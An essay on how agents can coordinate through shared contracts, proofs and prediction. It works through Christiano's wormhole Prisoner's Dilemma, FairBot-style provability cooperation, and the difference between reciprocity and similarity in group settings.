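Nesov has proposed a way for agents to coordinate without modeling each other in detail. They share what he calls a contract, a small calculation that each has decided in advance to follow on some matter, whatever the result. An agent can understand a contract completely while knowing very little about the others who follow it. Laws and moral principles work similarly, since each governs only a narrow part of a person's behavior, but for many people at once.

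Another participant tested the idea with an example in which a civilization splits into regions that can no longer affect each other. In one region, a reliable predictor will give $1 million to charity if you burn $1,000, and only $1,000 if you don't. Nesov answered that the contract here is the fact that this predictor exists and that you know about it. From that fact, a charitable person can conclude that they should burn the money, and the predictor can conclude that they will.

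The participant asked how anyone could know that a vast, complicated agent would follow a contract instead of laughing at those who had wasted resources on it. Nesov replied that the result of a calculation, such as 23 + 17, doesn't depend on who performs it. He also thought that a contract needs only general facts, such as how many agents follow it. The participant still found this too abstract.

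The objection seems right, because what a contract recommends and whether an agent obeys it are separate facts. Payor's group with a shared process has the same structure, and in that case PA can verify from each agent's code that the agent obeys. A contract still makes the problem smaller, since each agent only has to establish that the others follow one rule, rather than work out everything they might do.

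Contracts also change where an agent's influence comes from. Nesov argues that choosing an action is a poor way to influence a calculation that doesn't already take your behavior into account. If that calculation already responds to some contract, you can let the contract determine part of your behavior too. The contract's recommendations to everyone can then depend on your likely response.

### Measuring influence

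In 2022, Paul Christiano proposed a way to measure these effects. He imagines that two civilizations see each other through a wormhole for one day and will never meet again. Each chooses one person to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who cooperates takes on a 1% risk of death, and a player who defects exposes the other to a 2% risk. Each therefore has a 1% chance of dying if both cooperate and a 2% chance if both defect.

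Three quantities can give a player a reason to cooperate:

- **K (kindness)** is how much the player values the other's survival compared with their own.
- **C (correlation)** is how much more likely the other is to cooperate if the player cooperates, because the two make decisions in similar ways.
- **R (reciprocity)** is how much more likely the other is to cooperate if the player cooperates, because the other predicts the player and responds to the prediction.

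Cooperating costs the player 1 percentage point of survival. It saves the other player 2 points, which the first player values at 2K. It also makes the other more likely to cooperate by R + C, and the other's cooperation is worth 2 points, so this adds 2(R + C). Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if 2(R + C + K) is greater than 1, or:

> R + C + K > 0.5

This formula is slightly simplified. A player who cares about the other should also subtract K(R + C) to account for the risk that the other takes on by cooperating. If K and R + C are both 0.26, for example, cooperating is better according to the formula but not according to the full calculation. The formula is exact for a selfish player, whose K is 0.

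The threshold depends on the payoffs. Critch also used a game in which defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2, so the threshold there is again 0.5. In the earlier examples, where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, the threshold is one third.

R is the part that works through prediction, so we can use it to compare proof with simulation. The predictor in the last row of the table knows only that the agent belongs to a group of 100. It cooperates with a probability equal to the fraction of the group that cooperates.

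| Opponent | Chance it cooperates if the agent cooperates | Chance it cooperates if the agent defects | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot, if it can prove the agent's cooperation | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| FairBot, if it can't | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.01 | 100% | 1% | 0.99 |
| Predictor that can't tell the agent from 99 others, 49 of whom cooperate | 50% | 49% | 0.01 |

A perfect prover gives the agent only slightly more influence than a simulator does, and a smaller ε narrows the gap. But a prover might not find a proof. If the agent thinks FairBot will find one with probability *p*, then R is *p*, so the agent has more influence over FairBot than over the simulator only if *p* is above 99%.

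Simulation also responds to partial changes. If an agent that always defects starts cooperating 90% of the time, the simulator's chance of cooperating rises from 1% to about 90%, while the ordinary FairBot still defects.

The extra certainty of a proof mainly benefits the predictor, which can avoid ever cooperating with a defector. An agent that wants to influence its opponent cares at least as much about whether the opponent will detect its cooperation, and simulation can be a more dependable way to detect it.

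Proof does give the agent one advantage, since it can make R easier to establish. R compares what happens if the agent cooperates with what happens if it defects, and only one of these will occur. Agents that rely on estimates never get to test the other half of the comparison. For example, one agent might decide against a commitment because it expects its partner to react badly, when the partner would have welcomed it. Because the commitment is never made, neither agent discovers the mistake. With FairBot, the agent can rely instead on the general fact that FairBot defects against defectors.

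Christiano doubts that R is large between people or civilizations like ours. He thinks a high R requires much better prediction than we can manage today, though not a full simulation. A commenter objected that people are already good at guessing which of their friends would cooperate. Christiano replied that such guesses also depend on a friend's past behavior and on experience with similar people. A prediction based on someone's record may be accurate and still change very little with their present choice.

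### Members of a group

A predictor that can't tell an agent from 99 others gives that agent an R of only 0.01. This is far below the threshold, but the agent's choice also affects how the predictor treats the other 99.

Suppose each of the 100 plays a separate match against such a predictor. If one more of them cooperates, each of the 100 becomes 1 percentage point more likely to receive cooperation. In Christiano's game, this gives the group 2 points of survival in total, while the agent who cooperates loses 1. A selfish agent defects because it would get back only 0.02 points. An agent who cares about the others in the group as much as about itself should cooperate, however large the group is.

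Selfish agents can also have a reason to cooperate if they are similar. If an agent's cooperation raises the probability that each of the other 99 cooperates by *s*, then R is (1 + 99*s*)/100, which exceeds 0.5 when *s* is greater than about 0.495. The influence still depends on a prediction, but most of it now comes from the similarity between the agent and the rest of its group.

Agents have a different kind of influence over a predictor that uses a proof about the whole group. Suppose the predictor cooperates with all 100 agents if it proves that they all cooperate, and otherwise defects against all of them. If 99 cooperate, the remaining agent's R is 1, because its defection would make the statement false, and a sound system can't prove a false statement. If any of the other 99 defects, its R is 0. So an agent's R equals the probability that all the others cooperate.

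That probability falls quickly as the group grows. If each of the others independently has a 99% chance of cooperating, R is about 0.37 in a group of 100 and about 0.00004 in a group of 1,000. If the predictor instead requires only 90 of the 100 to cooperate, an agent makes a difference only when exactly 89 of the others do, which happens less than once in ten million cases with the same 99% chances.

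Critch's moral questions are closer to this last case, because they ask for the most common answer. He argues that exact ties are very unlikely, and by the same reasoning a single answer is very unlikely to decide the result. He accepts this, writing that all minds decide such questions together, with "essentially no control from any particular mind alone". A larger population makes the answer easier to predict and, for the same reason, harder for any one member to change. Proofs that reach more agents can therefore give each agent less influence.

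### What an agent covered by a theorem still controls

In the example of the 100 agents, each agent seems to have great power, since one exception would make the theorem false. Whether each agent really has that power depends on how the proof works.

A proof can rely on a rule that all the agents follow. For example, the theorem that two FairBots cooperate relies on both programs following FairBot's rule. If someone replaced one of them with a program that defects, the theorem would still be true, but it would no longer apply to that match. An agent can't refute the theorem by defecting, because defecting would mean that it wasn't following the rule.

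Alternatively, the group may consist of agents that share a feature that doesn't determine what they do, such as a promise to cooperate in their code. One member that broke its promise would then make "everyone in this group cooperates" false. But the promise alone isn't enough to prove that statement. The predictor would have to examine each member's code, so the proof would include a part about every agent, and each agent would have influence through the part about itself. If members can deviate without being detected, no sound predictor can rely on the promise.

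The objection that a general proof depends little on any individual agent is correct when the proof relies on a shared rule. It then matters whether an agent follows the rule, and the agent's designer may have decided that long before. When the proof treats each agent separately, each has as much influence as it would have over a predictor that studied it alone, as long as the others cooperate. But such a proof gets longer with every agent it covers, and loses much of the brevity that made general arguments attractive.

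It's unclear what an agent can still decide once a theorem correctly states what it will do. In *Comments on A critical agential account of free will, causation, and physics*, one commenter argues that "I will take action A" can't hold as a law, because the agent can falsify it by doing anything else. A reply compares this to opening a box that we believe contains a pear and finding an apple, which refutes our belief but doesn't change what is in the box.

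The two cases differ because an agent's belief about its own action can affect the action. An agent that follows the chicken rule does whatever it proves it won't do, so no theorem in its own system can rule out an action. But this also leaves it with no influence over a FairBot that uses the same system, because others can act on proofs about an agent only if it is predictable to them.

An agent without that rule can't refute a true theorem about itself, but the theorem may be true because of how the agent compares its options. Changing the payoffs tests this. If cooperating had a much lower payoff, an agent that compares payoffs might defect, and a different theorem would be true of it. CooperateBot would still cooperate, as would two FairBots, because their programmers made that choice and wrote code that doesn't refer to payoffs. An agent that does weigh its options still has to work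 out what would follow from an action it provably won't take, a problem that Soares and Fallenstein raised.

### Prediction and similarity

Christiano's formula adds R and C together, but they may not be distinct. One commenter considered reciprocity a kind of correlation. People may have evolved to be kind because their ancestors kept meeting others who were kind for much the same reasons. Their kindness would then come from a similar history, but it would also work as a rough prediction that the people they meet will be kind. The commenter saw no clear line between background similarity and prediction.

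Christiano conceded that "similarity" would have been a better name for C, but defended the distinction. In similarity, two people make the same choice because similar processes produced them. In reciprocity, Alice is more likely to cooperate *because* she expects Bob to, and her model of Bob resembles him because she built it that way. He classed evolved kindness as reciprocity, arguing that merely meeting kind people gives no reason to be kind, and that one must have learned to be kind in the situations where others are kind.

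A similar dispute concerns cooperation between distant agents who reason alike but never model each other. A skeptic pointed out that relying on similarity can also require circular reasoning. Suppose you resemble someone in every way except that you are thinking about the resemblance and they aren't. That difference may break the correlation your reasoning relies on, so you have to ask whether the two of you are still alike when you reason this way. A respondent agreed that this circularity is common but noted that correlation doesn't strictly require it. In principle, your action could be correlated with whether a rock falls, even though a rock makes no predictions that a deal could depend on.

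Suppose two copies of a program cooperate without reading each other's code. If someone replaces one copy with DefectBot, the other still cooperates, because it was never responding to its partner. A FairBot in the same position would defect. So a designer who submits a defector can exploit an agent that relies on similarity, though not one that accurately predicts its opponent. But for an agent already choosing its move, both kinds of dependence can be reasons to cooperate, at least under evidential decision theory. Both are present when a predictor sees only a group, since the predictor responds to what the group does, while each member affects the others only through similarity.

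Similarity can also let an agent influence very large numbers of others without a proof or a simulation. Christiano considers a universe in which many pairs of strangers play his game. One player's cooperation is evidence that others like them cooperate too. The average benefit that the player cares about is twice the product of average correlation and average kindness. The average loss is the average product of correlation and kindness, since the players who bear it are those most like the one deciding.

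Suppose a player has a correlation of 0.01 with everyone else and values each of the others' lives at 0.01 of their own. In a single match, cooperating is a clear mistake, but with more than about 9,600 players it is worthwhile, because the small effects on all the others outweigh the player's own loss. This result assumes that the player doesn't care most about the players most similar to them. Christiano says that some of the correlations seem almost impossible to assess, and that he wouldn't trust his own conclusions.
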